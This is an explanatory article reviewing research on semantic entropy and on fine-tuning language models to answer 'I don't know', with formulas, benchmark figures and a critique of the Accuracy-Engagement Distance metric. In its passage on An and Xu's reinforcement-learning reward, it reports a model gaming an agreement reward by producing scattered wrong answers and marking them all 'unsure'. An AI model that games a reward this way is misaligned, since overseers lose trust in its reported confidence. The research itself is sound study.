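# Fine-tuning language models to abstain using semantic entropy

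## What is semantic entropy, and which errors can it detect?

In October 2024, Benedict Aaron Tjandra and four colleagues at OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to fine-tune a language model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions it would probably get wrong. They identify these questions using semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when they ask it the same question several times.

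A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). This process does not guarantee that the text is true, and models often produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Researchers call these hallucinations, a term that covers errors with quite different causes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they change when someone asks the question again. In their example, a model is asked the medical question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Given the same instructions each time, it sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D.

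The answer can change because the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the most probable token almost always wins; at 1, tokens come up in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned. Several answers drawn this way give a rough picture of how the model spreads its probability over possible replies. Entropy turns that spread into a number. For outcomes $y$ with probabilities $P(y)$ it is

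$$H=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y),$$

which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

The formula is misleading when applied directly to text, because one answer can be worded in many ways. A model might write "Paris" in one sample and "The capital of France is Paris" in the next, and a calculation over strings counts these as two outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy, in natural logarithms, is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on one city. Semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers together before applying the formula, which gives 0.33.

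### Sampling, grouping and computing the score

Kuhn and colleagues' procedure starts by sampling $M$ answers to a question $x$ from a single model. It doesn't require modifying the model or supplying correct answers.

The answers are then grouped by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group when each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "in October 1998" entails "in 1998" but "in 1998" does not entail "in October 1998". A separate model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter network that its developers had fine-tuned on sentence pairs labelled for entailment. The model receives the question joined to each answer and classifies the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, first in one direction and then in the other. The input includes the question because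 "Paris" alone is not a claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

The algorithm rarely needs to compare all 45 possible pairs of ten answers. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so the algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, the classifier's labels matched theirs 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage of text.

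Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning affect the semantic entropy score. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The grouping step separated the year from the full date, which made a correct answer look like a confabulation. Whether the two answers count as the same depends on what the person asking wanted to know, and the entailment model doesn't have that information.

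The last step is the entropy itself. The probability of an answer $s$ is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the answers that express it:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x).$$

In principle the second sum runs over every meaning the model could express, and a handful of samples reveals only a few of them. The two Oxford papers deal with this differently. In 2023 the estimate was the plain average of $-\log P(c\mid x)$ over the groups found, which gives a stray meaning the same weight as the dominant one. The 2024 version rescales the group probabilities so that they add up to one and then weights each group by its own share:

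$$\mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_{i}\hat P_i\log\hat P_i,\qquad \hat P_i=\frac{P(c_i\mid x)}{\sum_j P(c_j\mid x)}.$$

Semantic entropy also uses a length-normalised probability for each answer instead of the raw one. This is based on the average log-probability per token, because longer sentences otherwise tend to get lower probabilities just for being long. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this adjustment has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

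They offer a simpler, discrete version as well, for models that return text without probabilities. It just counts. If group $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $M$ answers, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_i\frac{n_i}{M}\log\frac{n_i}{M}.$$

In their experiments the discrete version performed about as well as the weighted one. With ten samples and natural logarithms it gives these values:

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Discrete semantic entropy |
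|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| 9 + 1 | 0.325 |
| 5 + 5 | 0.693 |
| 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.940 |
| All ten differ | 2.303 |

In the fourth row, seven of the ten answers agree, but the question scores as more uncertain than one on which the model splits evenly between two answers. The three lone answers contribute 0.230 each, or 0.691 together, which is almost as much as the whole even split, and the majority group adds another 0.250. Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter, which is related to how dominant the leading answer is but not the same. A system that declined every question scoring above 0.8 would therefore decline this question and answer the evenly split one.

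### How well it picks out wrong answers

Both Oxford papers test semantic entropy as an error detector by scoring every question and checking whether the model's wrong answers tend to have higher scores. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

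Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA, where it was given a passage to consult. They counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference wording. For the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than entropy over strings. Simply counting the distinct meanings among ten samples captured much of the signal on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the samples had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. They also found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best, because samples at lower temperatures were too alike and those at higher temperatures were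 too often wrong.

In the 2024 paper, published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google queries and elementary maths problems. They withheld supporting passages because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to estimate the entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong against the reference answer. GPT-3.5 was the entailment model.

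Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. P(True), which gives the model a list of its own sampled answers and has it judge whether a proposed answer is true, averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled examples to predict correctness from the model's internal state averaged 0.687. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

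Those models are now several generations old, and semantic entropy does much worse in a newer comparison. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors under one protocol on 17 datasets, using two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models for the full comparison. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.587 and 0.660 depending on the model, and ranked between 11th and 16th of 17 entries (one detector appears in two versions). Most of the top-ranked detectors were classifiers trained on labelled examples from the same datasets, an advantage semantic entropy does not have. But on all four models it also scored below perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer and scored from 0.666 to 0.760, and below a length-normalised entropy over strings, which is close to the kind of measure that semantic entropy had beaten in 2024.

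Differences in set-up explain some of this. Li and colleagues drew five samples where the Oxford group drew ten, and they used a different entailment model. Their question-answering average also includes multiple-choice tests, where paraphrase is hardly a problem and grouping answers by meaning therefore helps little. On TriviaQA alone, with the smaller Llama model, semantic entropy scored 0.791, in line with the *Nature* average, but perplexity scored 0.831. Semantic entropy is therefore informative about short factual answers. The case for it as the best available detector was good in 2024 but looks weak on this evidence.

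Small samples also tend to understate semantic entropy because they can miss less common meanings. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another, with a different meaning, 10% of the time. The true semantic entropy is 0.325, but there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all give the common answer, making the estimate zero.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, address this with Bayesian statistics. Their estimator averages the entropy over a range of possible distributions over meanings that are consistent with the samples, which allows for meanings that have not appeared yet. Token probabilities narrow the range further. For example, if the sampled wordings of one meaning have a combined probability of 0.6, the meaning itself must have a probability of at least 0.6. The method can also draw more samples for questions whose entropy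 remains unclear. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to match its detection quality. The gain is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the estimator's AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for the discrete formula, and 0.763 against 0.734 with five.

### Errors that do not change from sample to sample

Better estimates of semantic entropy don't help detect an error that the model repeats every time. Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, just like ten identical correct answers, and sampling more of the same answer doesn't change that. Any training method that relies on the score will treat such a question as one the model should keep answering.

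Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect confabulations, which they distinguish from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data such as common misconceptions, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or reasons in a systematically flawed way. They argue that these errors can look the same as confabulations to a user but have different causes and need different remedies. Their AUROC figures still count every wrong answer, whatever its cause, so they describe the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations specifically.

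How much this matters depends on how many errors are consistent. The *Nature* paper argues that confabulations are a principal category of error, since semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect errors of any kind. But in the 2026 benchmark, SAPLMA, a similar classifier that also learns from the model's internal state, scored from 0.740 to 0.810 on question answering, far above semantic entropy on every model. Training on the same datasets helped SAPLMA, so the gap doesn't measure how common consistent errors are, but the 2024 ranking no longer supports the *Nature* paper's argument. One would expect consistent errors on TruthfulQA, one of the benchmark's datasets, because it tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Semantic entropy scored only 0.544 on it with the smaller Llama model, barely above chance.

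In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions whose answers the model knew. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, as well as Gemma-2-27B, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (the source of the Google queries in the *Nature* study). A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave that answer consistently, once when always choosing the most probable token and in five more samples at temperature 0.5.

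The researchers then asked the same questions with a different preamble. In the "Child" version, a child asks for help with a big school project. The "Alice-Bob" version describes two students taking a hard general-knowledge test that they can pass with half marks, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers that had been reliably right were now wrong. The team measured certainty for those errors in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and the 2023 version of semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

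Between 10% and 40% of the errors were classified as certain. These errors are unlikely to be due to chance, since the same questions tended to produce them under both preambles. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the overlap for Llama on TriviaQA was 16.7%, compared with 2.7% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning made the model more certain when it was wrong. Under the Child preamble, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

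The range is a share of errors, not of all answers, and the researchers chose their preambles to induce errors, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same people, partly addresses the second limitation. It adds "realistic" prompts, such as a plain instruction to answer accurately and avoid speculation, which human annotators rated as neutral. With these prompts, the three base models still gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 10.6% of the questions they knew, only slightly less than under Alice-Bob, and the paper puts the proportion of confident errors at 9% to 43%. If that is a proportion of the errors, the models made confident mistakes on fewer than one in twenty of the known questions.

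That is a small number, but it covers only part of what semantic entropy misses. Simhi and colleagues excluded the more familiar case of a model that has learned something false and repeats it confidently, and neither paper estimates how common that is. The results from Simhi and colleagues do point to a weakness in the sampling, which varies the random seed but keeps the wording of the prompt fixed. A model that consistently answers a question correctly under one preamble and incorrectly under another can therefore look certain both times. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method to sample over rephrasings of the question, which might expose some of these cases but would still miss a false belief that persists under every rewording.

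## How does the method teach a model to abstain?

A high semantic entropy score indicates that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't stop the model from giving that answer. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) adapt an earlier method, using the scores to build training examples in which the model declines to answer questions with high scores.

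In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary fine-tuning is partly responsible for hallucination. A model learns almost all its facts in pre-training, the long first stage of training. Fine-tuning then supplies the correct answer to every example question, including questions about facts the model never learned. Because no example has "I don't know" as its answer, the model learns to guess.

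R-Tuning has the model answer each training question once and compares the answer with the ground-truth label. The training text then gives the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure of it, and ends with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. A model trained this way still answers every question, but then states whether it is sure of its answer.

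R-Tuning-U, a variant in the same paper, sorts the questions by uncertainty instead. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7, and the half of the questions with the highest entropy over answer strings get "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning-U scored higher in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It also marks half the questions as uncertain regardless of how many the model can answer correctly. The sorting needs no labels, but the training text for both halves still contains the correct answers.

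Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to an uncertain question with a refusal. LLaMA-13B then answered 44% of the ParaRel test questions from familiar subject areas and got 87% of those right, whereas the original model answered them all and got 42% right. They still preferred to keep the answer and add a statement of uncertainty after it, because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from, and the model can then give an answer or express uncertainty but not both.

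Tjandra and colleagues used replacement for their own method and for the two earlier methods they compared it with. In their version of R-Tuning, the target is a refusal if the model was wrong and the model's own answer if it was right. Their R-Tuning-U uses an entropy threshold instead of the fixed half. Their baselines therefore differ from the methods Zhang and colleagues originally tested.

### Building the training examples

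The Oxford team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with 8 billion parameters. They took 2,000 training questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the biomedical set BioASQ, and SQuAD, whose questions were written about Wikipedia passages that the team did not show the model. They ran every experiment in both a short format, where the model answers in a few words, and a long format, where it answers in one complete sentence.

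For each question, the model first gives one answer at temperature 0.1. This is its "standard response", close to what it would say by default. It then gives ten more answers at temperature 1.0, which are used only to measure semantic entropy.

The team tried two entailment models for grouping the ten answers. One was DeBERTa, as in the earlier Oxford work, and the other was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger relative of the model they were training. The Llama prompt included a few worked examples. In one, "He met a pie-man" does not entail an answer that lists a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. In another, one sentence naming Anne Boleyn entails a second sentence naming her, although the correct answer to the question is Catherine Parr. The entailment model only has to compare the answers' meanings, not judge whether they are true.

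As before, answers that entail each other form a group, and the sizes of the groups give the discrete semantic entropy. (The code printed for this step in the paper's appendix appears to contain indexing errors. Its inner loop counts positions from the start of the list instead of from the current answer, so it would assign the wrong answers to a group.)

A threshold, $\tau$, then decides what the model will learn to say:

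$$\text{target}(q)=\begin{cases}\text{“I don't know the answer.”} & \text{if } \mathrm{SE}(q)>\tau\\ \text{the model's standard response} & \text{if } \mathrm{SE}(q)\le\tau\end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the question is "Which planet does the moon Titan orbit?" The standard response is "Saturn". Nine of the ten sampled answers are also "Saturn" and one is "Jupiter", which gives a semantic entropy of 0.325. This is below the threshold, so the training target is "Saturn".

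Suppose the question is "Who was the first mayor of Middlesbrough?" and the standard response is "Joseph Pease". Of ten samples, three agree with that response, two name Henry Bolckow, and the other five each name someone different. The semantic entropy is 1.83, so the target is "I don't know the answer." The method sets this target without using the correct answer, which is Bolckow. Under the original R-Tuning, the target would have been Bolckow's name followed by "I am unsure".

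The Middlesbrough question also shows why a single correct answer can be a poor sign of knowledge. Eight of the ten samples named someone other than Henry Bolckow, the correct answer. If the model had happened to name him on its one attempt, R-Tuning would have treated the question as known, while semantic entropy would still have led to a refusal.

### What the threshold means

Tjandra and colleagues tried nine entropy thresholds, evenly spaced from 0.25 to 2.25. Because entropy values are hard to interpret, the table shows how many of the ten samples must agree at each threshold for the model to keep its answer, assuming the remaining samples all differ from one another.

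| Threshold | Samples that must agree | Semantic entropy of that split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.325 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.639 |
| 1.00 | 7 | 0.940 |
| 1.25 | 6 | 1.228 |
| 1.50 | 5 | 1.498 |
| 1.75 | 4 | 1.748 |
| 2.00 | 3 | 1.973 |
| 2.25 | 2 | 2.164 |

With an entropy threshold of 0.25, the target is a refusal if even one of the ten samples differs in meaning from the other nine. With a threshold of 2.25, the target is a refusal only if all ten differ, since a single matching pair brings the entropy below the threshold.

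The rule is looser when the dissenting samples all give the same answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the model keeps its standard response even if the samples split evenly between two answers. A low threshold therefore risks making the model abstain too often, while a high one puts more guesses in the training set.

### Fine-tuning on the targets

The model then trains on the questions and their targets with the usual cross-entropy loss,

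$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{q}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\!\left(y^{(q)}_t\mid \text{prompt},q,y^{(q)}_{<t}\right),$$

where $y^{(q)}_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target for question $q$, and $y^{(q)}_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives each target token a higher probability. Nothing in the formula treats a refusal differently from an answer. "I don't know the answer" is simply the text that should follow certain questions, and the model has to work out what those questions have in common.

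To save computing power, the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. The team set the rank $r$ to 8 and applied the corrections to the query and value matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on and what information it takes from them. In Llama-3-8B, this gives about 3.4 million trainable numbers, or 0.04% of the model.

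Training ran for seven epochs (complete passes through the data) in batches of 48, or roughly 290 updates for a set of 2,000 questions. Even after training converged, the models did not reproduce all their targets. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that the low rank and the small training sets limited the results.

The method depends on the refusals carrying over to questions outside the training set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the targets it saw for such questions during fine-tuning. If those targets were confident guesses, the model guesses, and if they were refusals, it should refuse. The highest thresholds keep guesses as targets, so this finding is also a reason to be wary of them.

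### Moving the cost from use to training

Using semantic entropy as a detector requires sampling several answers to each question a user asks, so each reply takes five to ten times as much computation. Fine-tuning moves that computation to training. The model produces 11 answers to each of 2,000 questions, or 22,000 in all, and the same answers can be reused for every threshold. The deployed model then answers or refuses in a single pass, without repeated sampling or an entailment model.

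The disadvantage is that fine-tuning makes the threshold part of the model. Someone using a detector can make it stricter for medical questions and looser for trivia by changing one number, but they would have to retrain a fine-tuned model.

A single pass can work only if the model can predict from the question alone that its answers would vary, because the first few words of its reply commit it to answering or refusing before it has produced an answer to assess. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that this information is present. Three of the five people who wrote the abstention paper also worked on this one.

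A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token. Kossen and colleagues measured semantic entropy for each question from ten sampled answers. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that made the scores within each group as similar as possible, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the hidden state at one layer and one token. None of these steps uses ground-truth labels.

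When the probes read the hidden state at the end of the model's answer, they predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they read it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest values came from BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These questions tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe can score well just by recognising the type of question.

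Another experiment makes it less likely that the probes rely only on such shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages attached.

The researchers also compared their probes with ones trained on ground-truth labels to predict whether an answer was correct. On the datasets used for training, the two kinds performed about equally, with average differences ranging from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the label-trained probes to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probes. On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes did better in all six settings, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from a model's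 hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the world and on the quality of the labels. A probe trained on correctness may learn which topics the model handles well in one dataset, which is little help in another.

This is encouraging for abstention training, because a deployed model will get questions unlike those it trained on. But the evidence is indirect, since a probe reads information that is already there, while fine-tuning has to make the model act on it. In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with a conventionally fine-tuned model that answered each test question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. R-Tuning-U had higher average precision in all 12 comparisons, without repeated sampling. But it also answered more questions correctly, which raises average precision by itself,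 so the result doesn't prove that its uncertainty estimates were better.

### Does it work without labels?

Tjandra and colleagues say their method does not rely on ground-truth labels. This is true of the training targets, which come entirely from the model's own answers and the entailment model's judgements.

Choosing the threshold does require labels. For each training set, the team fine-tuned a model at each of the nine thresholds and kept the one with the lowest Accuracy-Engagement Distance on a separate validation set. This score counts wrong answers and missing correct ones, so computing it requires the correct answers to the validation questions, 500 for each dataset. R-Tuning needs labels for all 2,000 training questions, so the semantic entropy method needed about three-quarters fewer labels in these experiments.

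One could set the threshold without labels, for example with the rule that Kossen and colleagues used to separate high from low entropy. But that rule only finds a natural division in the scores, and doesn't measure whether refusing the questions above the threshold prevents more wrong answers than right ones.

Tjandra and colleagues also argue that labels can be noisy, which would make semantic entropy a better training signal even where labels are available. The transfer results from Kossen and colleagues support this, but later comparisons within a single dataset are less favourable to semantic entropy. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of probe on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, reading the hidden state just before the answer begins. The correctness probe averaged 0.801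 on TriviaQA against 0.745 for the entropy probe, and the two were level on BioASQ. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap on TriviaQA, where their best label-trained probes exceeded 0.96 for both of their main models and semantic entropy itself reached 0.910 and 0.810. Labels therefore seem worth using when they come from the kind of questions the model will face.

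Labels also make it possible to catch the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. If all ten samples had said that Titan orbits Jupiter, the semantic entropy method would have trained the model to answer "Jupiter". R-Tuning, as the Oxford team ran it, would have replaced that answer with a refusal. Training on "Jupiter" may do little new harm, since the model would probably have given that answer anyway, but it reinforces a mistake that the method was meant to prevent.

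How often this happens depends on the model. When Phillips and colleagues plotted the scores for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many answers, both correct and hallucinated, had a semantic entropy of zero. The correctness probe often gave these hallucinations a higher risk score. The probe was the better detector overall for that model, at 0.888 against 0.844 for semantic entropy, but semantic entropy was better for Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.884 against 0.813.

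In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) used agreement between samples as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying outputs and receiving a score. Their model earned the reward by marking an answer "sure" if at least half its samples agreed with it and "unsure" if they didn't. With this reward alone, the model ended up abstaining from almost every question, because it could score well by producing scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". An and Xu added a second reward for correct answers, which requires ground-truth labels. Under the Oxford method, which they call SE-Tuning, the model gains nothing by making its answers less consistent, because its targets are fixed before training begins.

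## How well did it work in the original experiments?

Tjandra and colleagues presented their results at SafeGenAi, a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with semantic entropy to the same model trained with R-Tuning or R-Tuning-U, and to the same model with no abstention training. The comparison with no abstention training matters most to someone deciding whether to use the method, but the paper's headline figures come from the comparisons with R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U.

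The team trained one model on each of the four datasets (TriviaQA, BioASQ, Natural Questions and SQuAD) and another on the first three combined. None of the questions came with supporting passages. In-distribution tests used the 500 validation questions from the training dataset (or all three sets of 500 for the combined model), and out-of-distribution tests used a dataset the model had not trained on. With two answer formats, this makes 36 settings. Each score is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

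The paper calls the few-word format Short-QA and the one-sentence format Long-QA. When Kossen and colleagues used similar instructions on the same four datasets, the sentences averaged about 100 characters and the short answers about 15. The results therefore don't show how well the method works on paragraphs, which can mix true and false claims.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also marked the answers. It received the question, the expected answers and the proposed answer, and judged whether the proposed answer matched an expected one in meaning. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models in this role on TriviaQA. Llama-3-8B agreed with human markers more than 80% of the time, but its Scott's pi, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 59 out of 100. The human markers scored 96, and Llama-3-70B scored in the high 80s. The judge models, especially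 the smaller ones, also tended to accept answers when uncertain.

These marking errors make every score less reliable, and they affect R-Tuning twice because the same judgements determine which of its training questions get a refusal. The stronger version of semantic entropy used Llama-3-70B to compare meanings, so when it beats R-Tuning, part of the reason may be that its training signal came from a better model.

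### The Accuracy-Engagement Distance

Accuracy on the questions a model answers is a poor measure of abstention. Tjandra and colleagues give the example of a model that answers all 2,500 questions in a dataset and gets 70% right. After fine-tuning, it answers only ten questions and gets seven right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but it gives 1,743 fewer correct answers.

Their alternative, the Accuracy-Engagement Distance (AED), counts both wrong answers and missing correct ones. For $D$ questions, of which the model answers $I$ incorrectly and $C$ correctly,

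$$\mathrm{AED}=\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(D-C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

This is the distance on a graph between the model's position, $(I,C)$, and that of a perfect model, $(0,D)$, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1. The first model in the example scores 0.30 and the second 0.71. Lower is better: a perfect model scores 0 and one that answers every question wrongly scores 1. (The paper's description reverses the two ends, but its formula and results do not.)

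The idea comes from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which plotted correct against incorrect facts in biographies and medical answers. The paper counted a change as a strict improvement only if the change added correct facts and removed incorrect ones. Abstention alone can't meet that standard, because a refusal never adds a correct answer. Scoring abstention with a single number requires choosing how many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one.

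If $i=I/D$ and $c=C/D$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers, AED is $\sqrt{(i^2+(1-c)^2)/2}$. The table shows the resulting trade-off for three kinds of behaviour. Its last column assumes a model that would get 62% of the questions right if it answered them all.

| Behaviour of a model with accuracy $a$ | AED | Value at $a=0.62$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | $1-a$ | 0.380 |
| Refuses everything | $1/\sqrt2$ | 0.707 |
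| Refuses exactly the questions it would get wrong | $(1-a)/\sqrt2$ | 0.269 |

Perfect abstention therefore lowers AED by 29.3%, regardless of the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning can lower it further only if it also makes some answers more accurate.

Now suppose the model could answer one more question, with probability $p$ of being right. Doing so adds to $i$ in proportion to $1-p$ and to $c$ in proportion to $p$. The quantity $i^2+(1-c)^2$ then changes in proportion to $2i(1-p)-2(1-c)p$, which is negative when

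$$p>\frac{i}{i+1-c}.$$

For a model that answers everything, $i=1-c$ and the break-even probability is one half. It drops below that once the model starts refusing questions. A model with 20% wrong answers, 50% correct answers and 30% refusals would improve its AED by answering any question it had more than a 29% chance of getting right. For a model with no wrong answers, the break-even probability is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right would improve its AED.

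Other scoring rules keep the break-even point fixed. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and counts refusals as zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model how confident it must be and setting the penalty to match. For a required confidence of $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, or nine points when $t$ is 0.9. AED never requires more than a 50% chance of being right for answering to be worthwhile, which is lenient for medicine and law, the fields Tjandra and colleagues use to motivate their work.

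### The average results

For each uncertainty-based method, the team chose the threshold that did best on the validation questions and ran it with three seeds. The table gives the average AEDs. "Llama" and "DeBERTa" are the entailment models used to compute semantic entropy.

| Method | Long-QA, in-distribution | Short-QA, in-distribution | Long-QA, out-of-distribution | Short-QA, out-of-distribution |
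|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| Semantic entropy (Llama) | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy (DeBERTa) | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| R-Tuning | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| R-Tuning-U | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |

In their introduction, Tjandra and colleagues report reductions in "hallucination rates" of up to 30.1% for long answers and 8.7% for short ones. Both figures are relative reductions in AED, and each is measured against the worse of the two earlier methods. For long answers, AED was 0.364, compared with 0.521 for R-Tuning-U. For short answers, it was 0.428, compared with 0.469 for R-Tuning. Against the better of the two methods, the reductions are 8.8% for long answers and 2.3% for short ones.

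On sentence-length answers, R-Tuning-U did much worse than no training, probably because it compares strings and ten sampled sentences rarely match word for word. Ten different strings have an entropy of 2.303, which is above the highest threshold the team tried, 2.25, so nearly every training question would get a refusal at every threshold tried. On BioASQ sentences, where lower scores are better, R-Tuning-U scored 0.654, close to the 0.707 for refusing everything, while the model before fine-tuning scored 0.354. The original version of R-Tuning-U might have avoided this problem, because it would have marked only half the questions as uncertain.

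The 30.1% reduction therefore largely reflects the harm done by a poor baseline. It is slightly larger than the 29.3% by which perfect abstention would reduce the model's score from before fine-tuning.

The gains over the original model are smaller. The last column of the next table compares each gain with the gain from perfect abstention. For Long-QA in-distribution, for example, fine-tuning lowered AED from 0.380 to 0.364, a drop of 0.016. Perfect abstention would have lowered it to 0.269, a drop of 0.111.

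| Setting | Fall in AED from the untouched model, Llama version | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-QA, in-distribution | 4.2% | 14% |
| Short-QA, in-distribution | 8.4% | 29% |
| Long-QA, out-of-distribution | 4.5% | 15% |
| Short-QA, out-of-distribution | 9.9% | 34% |

This calculation assumes that the original model answered every question. Its eight scores support this because each is a multiple of 1/500, as expected if AED is the share of wrong answers among the 500 validation questions from each dataset.

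A 4% fall in AED could reflect a much larger fall in hallucinations. Take a model that answers everything and gets 38% wrong. If training cut its wrong answers to 30% and its correct answers from 62% to 58%, its AED would be about 0.364. It would get the same AED if its wrong answers fell to 10% and its correct answers to 49.5%. Many people would prefer the second outcome for medical questions and the first for a pub quiz.

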